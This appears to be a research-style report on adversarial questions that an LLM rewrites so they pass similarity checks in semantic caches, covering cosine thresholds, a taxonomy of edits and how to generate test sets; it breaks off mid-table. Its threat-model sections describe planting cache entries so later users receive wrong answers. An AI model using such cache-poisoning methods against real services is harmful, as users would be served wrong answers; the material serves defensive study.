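# LLM-generated semantic adversarial questions: entity, number, polarity and category changes that pass similarity checks

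## Background: matching questions by similarity, and what counts as an attack

An LLM-generated semantic adversarial question is one that a large language model (LLM) has rewritten to look almost the same but need a different answer. *Enhancing adversarial resilience in semantic caching for secure retrieval augmented generation systems* (Afiffy, Fakhr and Maghraby, 2026) starts one of its examples with "Who won the 2022 Nobel Prize for chemistry?" The question "Who was awarded the Nobel Prize in chemistry for the year 2022?" has the same answer. "Who received the 2022 Nobel Prize for physics?" has a different answer, although it differs from the first question in only two words.

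The *original question* is the one someone starts from. A *paraphrase* rewords it but keeps its meaning and correct answer. An *edited question* is a fluent, near-identical version that has a different correct answer. An LLM can produce one by swapping a name, changing a number, reversing the direction of the question or, as with the physics prize, changing the category it asks about.

Software that compares questions by a similarity score often confuses questions that few readers would, such as one about chemistry and one about physics. The main case is the *semantic cache*, a store that returns an old LLM answer when a new question is similar enough to a stored one. Operators use these caches because LLM calls are slow and cost money. *GPTCache* (Fu and Feng, 2023) describes a widely used open-source cache that returned a stored answer in about 0.3 seconds on an ordinary Mac, compared with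 an average of 3 seconds for a fresh answer from ChatGPT. A traditional cache would help only when two users typed exactly the same words, but a semantic cache can also use one stored answer for "What is your return policy?" and "How can I return an item?", a pair that Afiffy and colleagues give as typical of customer support.

### One lookup, step by step

The comparison uses embeddings. An *embedding* is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes from a text. In Microsoft's setup guide for its Azure cloud, the embedding of the word "Hello" begins −0.0218, −0.0072, −0.0286. The comparison depends on where the whole vector lies relative to others, not on the individual numbers, which mean nothing to a reader. Kong's *Embedding-based similarity matching in AI Gateway* gives the example that "king" lies closer to "emperor" than to "otter".

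The usual score of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides out their lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. For the toy two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24, the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, and the score is 24/25 = 0.96.

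Suppose a cache already holds the chemistry question and its answer, Carolyn Bertozzi, Morten Meldal and Barry Sharpless. A second user types the paraphrase. The software computes the embedding of the new text and finds that the nearest stored embedding is the chemistry question's, with a similarity score of, say, 0.96. It then compares that score with a *threshold*, the similarity at or above which it reuses a stored answer. If the threshold is 0.9, the second user gets the three names at once, without a call to the LLM. If the best score were 0.85, the LLM would write a fresh answer, and the cache would store it with the new question. No step in this basic design checks whether the stored answer fits the new question.

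### Systems that match this way

Google Cloud's *Get started with semantic caching policies* describes nearly the same sequence for Apigee, Google's gateway between applications and the services they call. According to Google Cloud's *SemanticCacheLookup policy*, Apigee uses only the closest match, with a default threshold of 0.9.

Azure's version reverses the scale, so a lower score means greater similarity, and the cache reuses an answer only when the score is low enough. Microsoft advises operators to start with a threshold of 0.05 and adjust it. Its setup guide uses 0.15 as an example, and Microsoft warns on its reference page that values above 0.2 may produce mismatches. If the score is a cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity), 0.05 corresponds to a similarity threshold of 0.95, and 0.2 to 0.8.

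GPTCache is more elaborate. It fetches several close candidates and passes them to a separate similarity evaluator, which decides whether a candidate matches. Fu and Feng chose a threshold of 0.7. They stored one question from each of 30,000 pairs with the same meaning, then sent in the partners of 1,000 of them. The cache returned an answer 876 times, and 39 of those matches were wrong, or about 4%. This was an easy test, since every query had a true paraphrase in the store. The matches were also judged by using ChatGPT to rate how similar the two questions were, without checking whether the stored answer was right. Fu and Feng were uneasy about harder cases, writing that results that mean the opposite of the query are tolerable in a search engine but not in a cache. When they stored related sentences with different meanings, none produced a hit, but they suspected that this was because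 they had fine-tuned the evaluator on the same dataset.

Afiffy and colleagues treat GPTCache, Azure and Apigee as one design that embeds a single question, finds the nearest stored question and applies a fixed threshold. That is accurate for the embedding-only form of GPTCache that they tested, but not for every GPTCache configuration. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) also name AWS Bedrock and Alibaba's Higress as platforms with semantic caches.

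### Valid hits, false hits and what a threshold cannot do

Zhang and colleagues also supply the cleanest definition of what a cache ought to do. Let k be a stored question, E(k) its embedding and τ the threshold. Two sets of possible new questions q then matter:

- The valid set V_k holds every q that the answer stored for k fully satisfies, including the facts, constraints and instructions in q.
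- The accepted set A_k holds every q with cos(E(k), E(q)) ≥ τ.

In an ideal cache, the two sets would be the same. In practice, a question can lie in V_k but outside A_k, so the cache fails to reuse a good answer. A question can also lie in A_k but outside V_k. This is a *false hit*, in which the cache reuses a stored answer that is wrong for the new question.

Missed matches and false matches have different consequences. *MeTMaP* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) points out that after a missed match, the system falls back on its normal route and loses only some efficiency. The paper compares a false match to a web cache that delivers the wrong page.

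Whether a cache hit is valid depends on the stored answer as well as on the two questions. Zhang and colleagues imagine two users who both ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps, while the cache holds the answer "the Matterhorn". The questions match perfectly, but the hit is invalid because the tallest is Mont Blanc. Edited questions raise a different problem, because the stored answer can be correct for its own question and wrong only for the new one.

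The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold, and a short argument shows where it stops working. Take a valid question q⁺, such as the chemistry paraphrase, and an invalid one q⁻, such as the physics question. Suppose the invalid one scores at least as high:

cos(E(k), E(q⁻)) ≥ cos(E(k), E(q⁺))

The cache accepts q⁺ only if the threshold τ is no higher than the score of q⁺. Since q⁻ scores at least as high, the cache then accepts q⁻ too. If the paraphrase scores 0.91 and the physics question 0.95, a threshold of 0.9 accepts both, 0.93 accepts only the wrong one, and 0.96 rejects both. Giving each stored question its own threshold would not help with such a pair, because both questions are compared with the same k.

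However, if the cache also has an entry for the physics question, a new physics question will normally match that entry best, so the cache won't use the chemistry entry. A false hit of this kind therefore requires both a high similarity score and a cache with no entry for the question being asked.

The bad ordering probably arises fairly often, since a paraphrase may change many words and an edited question only one or two, but its frequency has to be measured. Wang and colleagues built their tests around this difference. Each test has a base sentence, a "positive" with the same meaning in a different structure, and a "negative" whose meaning conflicts with the base but whose structure stays closer to it. For ordinary traffic, Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the scores of correct and incorrect cache hits overlap.

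### Two kinds of adversarial text

Most research on adversarial examples, inputs crafted to make a model fail, deals with small changes that should not matter. For example, an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, and the model's output changes even though the meaning hasn't. Edited questions cause the opposite failure, in which the model gives the same output after the meaning has changed.

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) defines two kinds of adversarial example. Here f(x) is the model's output on input x, O(x) is the correct output, x′ is the altered input, and the model is assumed to have got x right. A "fickle" example has f(x′) ≠ f(x) although O(x′) = O(x). An "obstinate" example has f(x′) = f(x) although O(x′) ≠ O(x). In one obstinate example from the paper, a model that detects duplicate questions correctly accepted a pair about the difference between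 analog and digital systems. When "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one question, the model still called the pair duplicates, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

A semantic cache can fail to match a paraphrase, which is the fickle case and requires one extra LLM call. It can also match an edited question, which is the obstinate case and produces a false hit. Tuning the cache to reduce the first error can increase the second. For example, lowering the similarity threshold lets more paraphrases match, but it can also let more edited questions match.

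### History: over-stability and undersensitivity, 2017 to 2022

Researchers in language processing studied the obstinate kind under several names well before anyone applied it to LLM caches. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, called it overstability. They contrasted it with the known weakness of image classifiers, which could change their label for a picture when someone added invisible noise. In their text example, an overly stable model treats a sentence in which Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 the same as one in which Tadakatsu moved there in 1881.

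To exploit this, Jia and Liang took a question about a paragraph and replaced nouns and adjectives with antonyms ("domestic" became "foreign") and names and numbers with words that had similar word vectors ("ABC" became "NBC"). They turned the altered question into a statement with a made-up answer, had crowdworkers fix the grammar, and added the result to the end of the paragraph. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. LLMs now make similar swaps, but Jia and Liang left the question itself unchanged and used the altered version only to create the distracting statement.

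In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) altered the user's input. Their "Should-Change" edits added a negation ("I don't want some coffee") or substituted an antonym ("uninstall" for "install"), so a sound model ought to respond differently. One model, trained on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, scored 5.94 on a measure of whether its replies named the right actions. The score should have dropped after the edits, but it was 6.06 with the negations and 5.85 with the antonyms, neither a significant change. Training against such edits lowered the scores to 5.01 and 5.43, respectively. All these scores are low, so the experiment shows that the model ignored negation but not that it understood much else. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) described attacks on question-answering systems that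 relied too heavily on a few words of the question.

The closest earlier work on edited questions is *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, by Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020). They searched for altered questions to which a model gave the same answer with even greater confidence. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack. When they replaced Fort Caroline with Robert Oppenheimer, it gave the same answer with 99% probability. Swapping named entities fooled the model on more than half of the test questions, and swapping other words of the same grammatical type fooled it on up to 95%. The 95% figure is too high, however, because many of those swaps didn't produce valid attacks. When Welbl and colleagues checked 100 successful attacks of each type by hand,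 84% of the entity swaps had produced a proper question with a different answer or none, compared with only 51% of the other swaps. The rest were ungrammatical, made no sense or still had the old answer.

Two datasets from 2020 suggest a reason. *DuReader_robust*, a Chinese benchmark that tests the two weaknesses separately, found that baseline models lost much more accuracy on over-stability than on over-sensitivity. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* found that models mostly ignored small meaning-changing edits rather than being confused by them. A manual check of 647 questions from existing datasets found only one where such an edit occurred naturally and changed the answer. Training on data like that gives a model few examples from which to learn the distinction.

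Chen and colleagues then showed that a standard defence could make a model more vulnerable to antonym attacks. They trained BERT to withstand synonym swaps when judging whether one sentence follows from another. The attack success rate, here the share of attacks that left the model with a wrong output, fell from 36% to 11% for synonyms but rose from 56% to 63% for antonyms. With RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%. Their explanation is that the distance a model works with does not match meaning, so a harmless rewording can be farther from the original than a harmful edit. A similarity threshold fails for the same reason. When they trained BERT on both kinds of edit, the rates were more balanced, but antonym attacks still succeeded 34% of the time and synonym attacks 26%.

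All of these experiments used models that are now old. A current LLM could easily tell the chemistry prize from the physics prize, but on a cache hit the question never reaches the LLM. The match depends on the embedding model, which is often small. Fu and Feng ran GPTCache with a compact relative of BERT, and Afiffy and colleagues' 2026 baseline uses another, all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

### Accidental and planted false hits

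A false hit can happen without an attacker. If the chemistry question is in the store and the next user asks about physics in good faith, that user will receive the names of three chemists if the similarity score is high enough. The wording of the answer may not reveal the error. This reliability problem arises whenever people ask about neighbouring years, places or products.

An attacker can also cause one on purpose by planting an entry that later users will hit. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker sends requests through the normal interface and cannot directly access the cache's storage. The attacker writes a query similar to one that others are likely to ask, gets the LLM to produce a harmful answer, and waits for the cache to serve that answer to someone else. In the attacks they study, the query combines a rewrite of the target question with added content that steers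 the LLM.

Edited questions make a simpler version of the attack possible. The attacker asks about the physics prize, the LLM answers truthfully, and the cache stores a correct pair. A later user who asks about chemistry and matches that entry gets the names of the physics winners. Nothing in the stored pair is false or suspicious, so a filter that looks for malicious text has nothing to detect. However, the attacker can only plant answers that are correct for some similar question. If the cache already holds the chemistry question, a new chemistry question will usually match that entry instead, so the attack works best on questions that nobody has asked yet or whose entries have expired.

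Cosine similarity gives the same score in either direction, so if two questions collide by accident in one order, an attacker can exploit the same pair in the other. Afiffy and colleagues assume an attacker who picks about 300 frequent intents (groups of questions that share one correct answer) and floods the system with edited versions of each. The damage also reaches users more directly than when someone poisons the documents an LLM consults because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the LLM still processes the poisoned text before it answers, whereas a cache sends the stored answer straight to the user.

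Operators can limit planting by not sharing entries between strangers. Azure has a setting for this, and Microsoft suggests using it to separate users or groups of users. Separation leads to fewer hits and so reduces the savings, which come largely from many people asking the same things. It also doesn't prevent accidental wrong matches, since one person who asks first about chemistry and then about physics can still get the wrong laureates.

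## The four kinds of edit

Afiffy and colleagues list four types of edited question: entity substitution, numeric drift, polarity inversion and category substitution. They do not define the types, and they name some of them inconsistently. Numeric drift also appears as "numeric perturbation", and polarity inversion as "polarity/logical direction inversion". One list has "broader semantic divergence" in place of category substitution, so the fourth type may have begun as a catch-all for edits that did not fit the other three. They print nine original questions, each with a paraphrase and an edited version, but do not say which type of edit each one illustrates. The definitions and sorting below are therefore this report's interpretation.

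It helps to write a question as a function. The function is the property that the user wants to know, and its arguments say what the user wants to know it about. The question about the Statue of Liberty's height, and the edited version about the Eiffel Tower, become:

height(Statue of Liberty) = 93 metres

height(Eiffel Tower) = 330 metres

This entity substitution changes an argument, as does numeric drift, which turns location(Super Bowl, 2022) into location(Super Bowl, 2023). Polarity inversion reverses the function, as when largest(planets) becomes smallest(planets). Category substitution can replace the function with a different one, as when director(*Dune: Part Two*) becomes composer(*Dune: Part Two*). In most of the difficult cases, including the last three rows of this table, the difficulty is deciding whether the correct answer changes.

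| Published change | Answer to the original | Answer to the edited question | Likely type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the Statue of Liberty → Eiffel Tower | 93 metres | 330 metres | Entity |
| Population of New Zealand → Australia in 2023 | About 5 million | About 27 million | Entity |
| Start of digital SAT exams for American students → students in Europe | 2024 | 2023 | Entity |
| Location of the Super Bowl in 2022 → 2023 | Inglewood, California | Glendale, Arizona | Numeric |
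| Winners of the 2022 Nobel Prize for chemistry → physics | Bertozzi, Meldal, Sharpless | Aspect, Clauser, Zeilinger | Category |
| Director → soundtrack composer of *Dune: Part Two* | Denis Villeneuve | Hans Zimmer | Category |
| Genre of the drama → comedy *Good Sam* | Medical drama | Unclear | Category, with a doubtful premise |
| Date of a film's premiere → date of its cancellation | January 2, 2022 | None, since it went ahead | Polarity, with a false premise |
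| A coach's job "before returning to" → "after leaving" a team | Defensive coordinator | Defensive coordinator | Polarity, but with the same answer |

### Entity substitution

An entity substitution replaces a named person, place, work or organisation with another. The property being asked about stays the same, and so does the form of the answer, such as a height in metres, which makes a false hit hard to notice. Someone who asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is and reads "93 metres" gets a believable height for a monument.

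A replacement name should be of the same type as the original. *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) followed this rule when it swapped names in news summaries to make false versions, whereas earlier work had allowed a place to replace a person. Edited questions need the stricter rule because they have to sound natural, and nobody would ask "How tall is the French Revolution?" even though it is grammatical.

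Swapping an entity can force changes elsewhere in the sentence. The original question is about the height of the Statue of Liberty including its pedestal. The edited version is about the height of the Eiffel Tower including its "base", which is an odd thing to specify for a tower without a pedestal.

The SAT pair fits the definition only loosely, since "American students" is a group and not a proper name. It still belongs here because the edit replaces one place with another and keeps the exam the same. The answer changes only because students outside the United States got the digital exam a year earlier.

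### Numeric drift

Numeric drift changes only a number, date or quantity. The answer to "Which element has atomic number 26?" is iron, but changing 26 to 27 makes it cobalt. In *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe COGNI, their system for answering questions about company data at PayPal. They worry about confusing "MAU in Q1 2024" with "MAU in Q1 2025" (MAU usually stands for monthly active users). A figure from the wrong year would look normal in a report.

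A number edit requires a question that contains a number, and many don't. Only three of the nine published originals contain a year. In *BioNLI*, Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian (2022) made false versions of the concluding sentences of biomedical abstracts, using every kind of edit that each sentence allowed. In a development set of 3,000 conclusions, they could swap a number in 543, and could replace a protein or chemical with one from outside the abstract in 2,584.

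Years are hard to classify. In "the 2022 Super Bowl", the year is a number, but it also identifies a particular game, Super Bowl LVI. Wang and colleagues find numbers with a pattern that matches digits, so they treat 2022 like any other number. Rathore and colleagues count a change of time period as entity substitution. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) puts entities, numbers and dates in a single class. It describes SQuAD 2.0, a dataset that pairs Wikipedia paragraphs with questions, many of which the paragraph cannot answer. *Cause and Rationales for Unanswerability in SQuAD 2.0 Dataset*, a later relabelling of those questions, has one class for numbers and dates and another for other entities.

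A workable rule is to classify an edit by the text it changes. An edit that replaces a number is numeric drift, even when the new number refers to a different event, as in the Super Bowl pair. The rule has to cover numbers in any form, because "Super Bowl LVI" can become "Super Bowl LVII", and "third assessment report" can become "fourth assessment report". A pattern that matches only digits would miss both changes. If a defence checks names and numbers separately, an edit that neither check recognises gets through.

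A second difficulty with the Super Bowl pair is that "the 2022 Super Bowl" in the published paraphrase can mean either the game played in 2022 or the game that decided the 2022 season. The latter was played in Glendale in February 2023, so a fan who counts by season could reasonably answer Glendale, which is the correct answer to the edited question. The original question avoids this ambiguity by asking where the game is held in 2022.

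### Polarity inversion

Polarity inversion keeps the subject of a question and reverses its direction. A negation can turn "Which planets have moons?" (all but Mercury and Venus) into "Which planets have no moons?" (Mercury and Venus). An antonym can turn a question about the largest planet (Jupiter) into one about the smallest (Mercury). Reversing a relation can turn "Who succeeded Abraham Lincoln as president?" (Andrew Johnson) into "Who preceded Abraham Lincoln as president?" (James Buchanan).

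Adding a negation and substituting an antonym produce different questions. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), a test of embedding models, classes the result of a negation as a contradictory or contrary statement and the result of an antonym as a polar opposite. For example, "Which planet in the solar system is not the largest?" has seven correct answers, while "Which planet in the solar system is the smallest?" has one.

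None of the nine published pairs is a clean case of polarity inversion. The cancelled premiere and the coach's job come closest, but both have problems, discussed below. Rathore and colleagues offer a simpler pair, "revenue growth" and "revenue decline", though even there the answer may not change in substance. If revenue fell by 3%, growth was −3% and the decline was 3%. The stored answer "revenue fell by 3%" works for both questions, but "−3%" could mislead someone who asked about the decline.

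The same problem is more acute with yes-or-no questions. If a museum closes on Mondays, "Is the museum open on Mondays?" needs the answer "no", and "Is the museum closed on Mondays?" needs "yes". A cache that stored only "No" for the first question will mislead a user who asks the second, whereas the stored answer "The museum is closed on Mondays" is correct for both. Whether this edit causes a false hit therefore depends on how the LLM phrased its first answer.

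A negative word can also leave a question's answer unchanged. "Isn't the museum open on Mondays?" contains a negation, but English speakers answer it as they would the positive form. An automatic rule that adds "not" to a question and assumes the answer has changed will sometimes produce a paraphrase.

### Category substitution

Category substitution changes the kind of thing the question is about but keeps the rest of the setting. In the *Dune* pair, the film stays the same but the person's role changes, and in the Nobel pair, the year and prize-giver stay the same but the prize's field changes.

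These two edits are less alike than a shared label suggests. In the function notation, the *Dune* edit replaces the function, since director becomes composer. The Nobel edit leaves the function alone and changes an argument:

winner(Nobel Prize, chemistry, 2022) → winner(Nobel Prize, physics, 2022)

This edit is a category change if the Nobel Prize is treated as one entity with several fields, but it could equally be called an entity substitution, with "the Nobel Prize in Physics" as the name of a prize. Either reading fits the sentence, so a study that reports results for each type would have to choose one in advance. Otherwise, two people could count the same pair differently.

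A category change can alter the form of the answer, which an entity substitution rarely does. If "director" becomes "composer" in the question, the answer is still a person's name, so a false hit looks plausible. If "director" becomes "running time", the answer should be a number of minutes, and a user would see at once that "Denis Villeneuve" is wrong. An attacker who wants a wrong answer to go unnoticed would choose a category whose answers look like the original's.

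### Combined edits and answers that stay the same

An LLM asked to rewrite a question can make several changes at once. "Who received the 2021 Nobel Prize for physics?" differs from the chemistry question in year and field, so it combines numeric drift with category substitution. In the SAT pair, the edit changes the place and replaces "When" with "In which year", which narrows the answer from a date to a year. If each pair can have only one label, one of the changes goes unrecorded.

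Changes can also cancel each other out. The answer to "Who succeeded James Buchanan as president?" is Abraham Lincoln. Reversing the relation and replacing the name gives "Who preceded Andrew Johnson as president?", and the answer is still Lincoln. Either change alone would have produced a proper edited question with a different answer.

The same thing happened in a published pair. The original question asks what position Jason Semore, an American football coach, held at Valdosta State before returning to Georgia Tech. The edited version asks what role he took on there after leaving Georgia Tech. The edit replaces two words with their opposites, "before" with "after" and "returning" with "leaving". According to Georgia Tech's *Semore Named Yellow Jackets’ Linebackers Coach*, Semore worked at Georgia Tech in 2019 and 2020, was defensive coordinator at Valdosta State in 2021, and then went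 back. His single season at Valdosta State came after he left Georgia Tech and before he returned, so the answer to both questions is "defensive coordinator". A cache that reuses the stored answer here is therefore correct, and the match should not count as a successful attack.

Even a single, correctly made edit can leave the answer unchanged. Barack Obama was US president in both 2013 and 2014, so changing the year from 2013 to 2014 in a question about who was president does not change the answer, but changing it to 2018 does. Changing "Two" to "One" in a question about *Dune: Part Two* changes the answer if the question asks for the release date, but not if it asks for the director, because the same person directed both films. Whether an edit changes the answer depends on facts that are not in the question, so no rule about which words to replace can guarantee a different answer.

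Afiffy and colleagues give another example, though they don't remark on it. In a separate test of paraphrasing, they faulted a small model for changing a question about who scored the winning goal in the 2014 World Cup final to one about who the goalscorer was. Dropping "winning" broadens the question, but the answer stays the same because Mario Götze scored the only goal of that match. The same omission would have changed the answer for the 2018 final, which France won 4–2.

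### False premises and unanswerable questions

Some edits produce a question with no answer. One original question asks when the concert documentary *Carole King & James Taylor: Just Call Out My Name* premieres. CNN announced the broadcast for January 2, 2022, and *Carole King and James Taylor Documentary 'Just Call Out My Name'*, a notice on King's website, confirms that it aired that evening. The edited question asks when the premiere was cancelled, but it was never cancelled.

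*Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) defines such false-premise questions as ones based on incorrect presuppositions. It classes them as one type of unanswerable question in an analysis of 800 examples from two existing datasets, which cover six languages. These questions therefore arise without an editor, and a cache will receive them in ordinary use.

The correct response to a false-premise question is to reject the premise. The cached reply "January 2, 2022" would imply that the premise is true, because the user would take it as the date of the cancellation. Returning it is a false hit, and the new question can reasonably count as an edited question even though it has no direct answer.

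*Good Sam* is harder to judge because two works share the title, and the wording alone doesn't show which one the user means. The original question asks for the genre of the drama, and the edited version asks for the category of the comedy. If the user means the 2022 television series about a heart surgeon, the edited question's premise is false, and the stored answer "medical drama" usefully corrects it. If the user means the 1948 comedy film with Gary Cooper, the edit has in effect substituted one work for another, and the stored answer is wrong.

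Gautam et al. (2023), in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions*, made unanswerable questions by swapping entities and antonyms in answerable ones, to train models to recognise when they should not answer. Afiffy and colleagues use both edits, among others, to get a question with a different answer. The same edit can serve both purposes because "unanswerable" in this research means that the available text does not contain the answer.

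In one of Rajpurkar and colleagues' examples, a paragraph on climate change mentions the 9–88 cm rise in sea level projected in the Third Assessment Report of the UN's climate panel, and the question asks for the projection in the fourth report. The question is unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0 because the paragraph doesn't contain the fourth report's range, which was 18–59 cm. For a cache in front of an LLM with wider knowledge, the same question would be an ordinary case of numeric drift, and 9–88 cm would be a convincing wrong answer.

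People also struggle to write such questions reliably. Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and were told to make them impossible to answer from the paragraph alone. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of these questions at random and found that 7 were answerable.

### Other ways to divide the same edits

The most detailed alternative is the set of eight relations in MeTMaP, from which Wang and colleagues build their tests. They looked through 500 pairs of sentences with conflicting meanings from each of six datasets and noted how one sentence differed from the other. Six of the relations concern single words or short phrases:

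- Word swap exchanges the positions of two words. "The only industry in the town is light farming" becomes "The light industry in the town is only farming".
- Object substitution replaces a noun or pronoun. A book that was unreadable to Carl becomes one that was unreadable to Richard.
- Action substitution replaces a verb.
- Negative expression adds a negation or uses an antonym, so that "disappointing" becomes "upbeat".
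- Word deletion removes a word or phrase, such as the year in which something happened.
- Quantifier substitution changes a numeral. A sewer system built in 1865 moves to 3016.

The other two work on whole sentences. Back translation covers the errors introduced by translating a sentence into another language and back, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a free combination of the word-level relations. Inference generation removes from a passage the evidence that supported a claim.

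Wang and colleagues sort the word-level pairs with a short program, whose rules show how its categories differ from the four types. The program lower-cases both sentences and splits them into words. If the two lists contain the same words in a different order, it records a word swap. If exactly one word differs, it checks whether that word is a numeral, and if not, it looks up the part of speech. It labels a change between two nouns an object substitution, between two verbs an action substitution, and between two adjectives or adverbs a negative expression. If the only difference is that one sentence has extra words, it labels the pair a negative expression when those words include "not", and a word deletion otherwise.

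These rules classify edits by grammar, whereas the four types classify them by what the question is about. A program can apply the rules without understanding the question, but some of the results are odd. Replacing "red" with "blue" counts as a negative expression, although blue is not the opposite of red. Changing chemistry to physics and changing France to Spain both count as object substitutions, so the rules don't separate category edits from entity edits. Of the nine pairs that Afiffy and colleagues print, the rules would label only the Super Bowl pair, because it is the only one that differs in exactly one word.

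*Sentence Smith* classifies by meaning and stays automatic. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, turn a sentence into a graph that records who does what to whom, change the graph, and generate a new sentence from it. They define five changes:

- Polarity negation negates some part of the sentence.
- Role swap exchanges two participants, so that the tiger bites the snake and not the other way round.
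- Underspecification removes a detail, such as what the snake bit.
- Antonym replacement substitutes an opposite.
- Hypernym substitution puts a more general term in place of a specific one, so "penguins can't fly" becomes "birds can't fly".

A hypernym substitution replaces a term with a more general one, such as "snake" with "animal", while a category substitution replaces it with another term at the same level, such as "chemistry" with "physics". Michail and colleagues, who extend the method to other languages, keep four of the five changes and drop underspecification.

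The table below matches these five schemes to the four types. The matching is again an interpretation, because none of the schemes was written with the four types in mind.

| | MeTMaP | Sentence Smith | BioNLI | SQuAD 2.0 | COGNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity substitution | Object substitution | None | Random entity from inside or outside the text | Entity swap | Entity substitution (region) |
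| Numeric drift | Quantifier substitution | None | Number swap | Entity swap | Entity substitution (time period) |
| Polarity inversion | Negative expression | Polarity negation, antonym replacement | Verb negation, lexical polarity reversal | Negation, antonym | Polarity reversal |
| Category substitution | Object or action substitution | None | None | None | Entity substitution (business metric) |
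| Outside the four types | Word swap, word deletion, back translation, inference generation | Role swap, underspecification, hypernym substitution | Swapped names or positions of the two entities, two model-generated kinds | Mutual exclusion, impossible condition, other neutral | Intent variation, temporal staleness |

All five schemes include polarity inversion, but none has a separate class for category substitution, partly because MeTMaP, *Sentence Smith* and *BioNLI* edit statements rather than questions. A statement that Villeneuve directed a film has a verb to replace, but it has no "thing asked about". COGNI deals with questions, but its very broad entity class includes category edits. Asking for a different business metric, region or quarter counts as entity substitution, so this one class covers the entity, number and category types.

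The share of questions covered by the four types differs between two labellings of SQuAD 2.0. In the sample of 100 questions, half fell under these types: 21 involved a change of entity, number or date, 20 an antonym and 9 a negation. Another 43 were unanswerable for other reasons. *Cause and Rationales for Unanswerability in SQuAD 2.0 Dataset* starts its relabelling from 16,403 seed labels, about 89% of which are entity, number, negation or antonym. The two sets of classes are nearly the same, so the gap probably comes from how the seed questions were chosen or how strictly the labellers applied the classes. Neither figure estimates how often real users' questions differ in these ways, because crowdworkers wrote the SQuAD questions to be deceptive.

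### What the four types leave out

Role swaps are the most obvious omission. "How many euros is one dollar worth?" and "How many dollars is one euro worth?" use almost the same words, but if the first answer is 0.8, the second is 1.25. "How do I convert a PDF to a Word file?" can be reversed in the same way. The phrase "logical direction inversion" could include role swaps, as it includes the change from "succeeded" to "preceded". But a role swap doesn't replace a word with its opposite, and none of the published pairs contains one. Bastan and colleagues could swap roles in every sentence in *BioNLI* because each one described an interaction between two substances.

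Deleting or adding a word also falls outside the scheme. Afiffy and colleagues themselves contrast "Where is your shop?" with "Where is your shop safe?", where the added word turns a request for directions into a request for the location of the valuables. Wang and colleagues point out that a sentence with a detail such as a date implies the same sentence without it, but not the reverse. A general answer may therefore fail someone who asked about a particular case. Adding a condition has the same effect. In one SQuAD 2.0 example, the paragraph describes a charge that the broadcaster BSkyB waived for subscribers with two or more premium channels, and the question asks what it gave away unconditionally.

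Small logical words such as "every" can also change an answer. Brazil is the only team to have played in every men's football World Cup, but dozens have played in at least one. Quantifier scope, the order in which such words apply, can change the answer too. The answer to "Which film did all the critics choose?" is one film that they agreed on, whereas the answer to "Which film did each critic choose?" is a list. Despite its name, MeTMaP's quantifier substitution does not cover these changes, because it finds only numerals written in digits.

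A user may also keep the subject and change the task. "Summarise this contract" and "Translate this contract" need different outputs. Rathore and colleagues call the equivalent in business data "intent variation", meaning the difference between looking up a figure, comparing two figures and describing a trend. "Intent" here means a kind of analysis, not a group of questions with one answer. Category substitution is similar, but the edited question still asks for a single fact.

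Finally, words such as "latest", "current" and "now" can make a stored answer wrong without any edit to the question. "Where was the 2023 Super Bowl held?" and "Where was the latest Super Bowl held?" had the same answer until February 2024, when the game was held in Las Vegas. Rathore and colleagues list this as a separate failure, temporal staleness. It also appears in a group of examples that Afiffy and colleagues present as harmless, which contains four ways of asking what Tesla charges for its Full Self-Driving software, each with "now", "currently" or "new". The stored answer is $15,000, but Tesla cut the price to $12,000 in September 2023.

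## Generating edited questions with a language model

An LLM can easily change a year or a name in a question, and the result will usually read well. But the correct answer may stay the same, so most of the work in building a test set is checking that every edited question needs a new answer and every paraphrase keeps the old one. Otherwise, the test results will reflect the generator's mistakes as well as the cache's.

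### One question from start to finish

"Which city hosted the 2012 Summer Olympics?" is a suitable original question because it has one short answer, London, that anyone can look up and that will not change. "Which city will host the next Summer Olympics?" would be a poor choice because its answer changes over time. The person building the set records the answer along with acceptable variants, such as "London, England", so that a later comparison doesn't treat them as different answers.

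An LLM then writes paraphrases. "In which city did the 2012 Summer Olympics take place?" is fine, but "Which country hosted the 2012 Summer Olympics?" changes the answer from London to the United Kingdom. "Which city hosted the 2012 Olympics?" drops "Summer", which is harmless because there were no Winter Games that year. In a question about 1992, the same omission would leave two answers, Barcelona and Albertville.

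A prompt can reduce this drift by listing forbidden changes. In *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) included such a list when they prompted Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to reword questions for a system that answers from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. The list forbids weakening a verb ("won" to "shortlisted for") and widening the scope ("official language" to "spoken language").

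Next comes the edit itself. The request names one type, here numeric drift, and asks for several candidates that change one number and nothing else. It also asks for each candidate's new answer, so that the checker has something to compare. Suppose the model returns these four:

| Candidate | Correct answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Which city hosted the 2016 Summer Olympics? | Rio de Janeiro | Keep |
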